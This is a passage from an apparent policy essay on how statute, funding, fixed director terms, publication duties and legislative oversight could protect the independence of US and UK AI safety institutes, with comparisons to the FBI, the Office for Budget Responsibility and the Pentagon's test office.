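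| Fixed-term director | A harder dismissal for Burns, if the law required a cause | Slower replacement of a poor director | A president could still deny the director a security clearance |
| Duty to publish | A legal obstacle to the June halt | Time to check and edit each report | Agencies and companies may share less |
| Reporting to the legislature | Earlier notice to Congress of the halt | Staff time for reports and hearings | A need for secure annexes and trusted readers |

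A statute would protect the institute's purpose better than it would protect its staff or budget. Oduro (2025) notes in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the US institute's mission had included working with academics and civil society until Howard Lutnick rewrote it in 2025. A law could have required Lutnick to keep them involved. It would not necessarily have given their views any influence, since Oduro says a proposed working group on society and technology had become one on safety and security before Lutnick arrived.

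The staff have also been vulnerable. On the first day of Trump's second term, his personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who are easier to dismiss. Almost everyone at the new institute was on probation, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, though the feared dismissals did not happen. A statute that named the institute but did not protect its staff might have kept the institute in existence with no one working there.

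Funding is another weak point in the centre's independence. NIST puts the centre's 2026 funding at $11 million. Transformer puts it at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. By that count, a third of the year's money was a loan from a fund that the executive branch runs. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in June, would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million, the most that the House's budget rules then allowed. It would also require a study of moving the centre out of NIST.

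Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the departments of Energy, State or War, partly because Commerce's job is to promote growth. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience of classified work. Moving the centre would reduce the commercial conflict of interest but not the president's power over it, and the War Department would probably publish even less.

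A fixed term protects a director only if the law limits dismissal. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump fired James Comey less than four years into his. American courts have restricted Congress's power to protect the heads of executive agencies from dismissal by the president. Britain has a stronger model in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the official economic forecasts. The government cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee. Parliament could give the Commons science committee the same power over the UK institute's director. A vacancy might then last longer, but the committee could stop a minister from removing the director for an unwelcome report.

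A recent American case shows how easily a government can get round a duty to publish. The law requires the Pentagon's independent test office, which reviews new weapons, to put its annual reports to Congress online. In 2026 the office moved all of them, including reports that had been public for years, to a system that requires a Defense Department access card. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports, according to Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier ordered cuts that removed about 74 per cent of the office's staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget.

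The official's worry may be justified, since an AI model can search thousands of pages for a pattern that a human reader would miss. But officials could use the same argument to withhold almost any report on AI safety. A workable law would set a deadline for publication and let an institute withhold specific details but not whole reports. The deadline might be three months after testing, about as long as the Mythos 5 review took. If officials wanted more time, they would have to give a parliamentary or congressional committee the full report and their written reasons for the delay.

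Legislators could then judge whether a delay was meant to protect security or to avoid embarrassment. They would need a few members and staff with access to secret material, and agencies might still withhold their most sensitive findings. Making the institute part of the legislature would distance it further from the president, but the drawbacks would be greater. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, is led by an official who serves a 15-year term and whom the president cannot dismiss, yet intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits. An AI institute in that position could lose the classified tests and borrowed experts that its present work depends on.

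Congress can do some of this without a new law. When Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the centre's unpublished assessments and question its officials under oath. Lau and colleagues report that incoming chairs have already promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. The administration may resist by citing secrecy, and a court fight over a subpoena could last so long that a report on a particular model is no longer useful.
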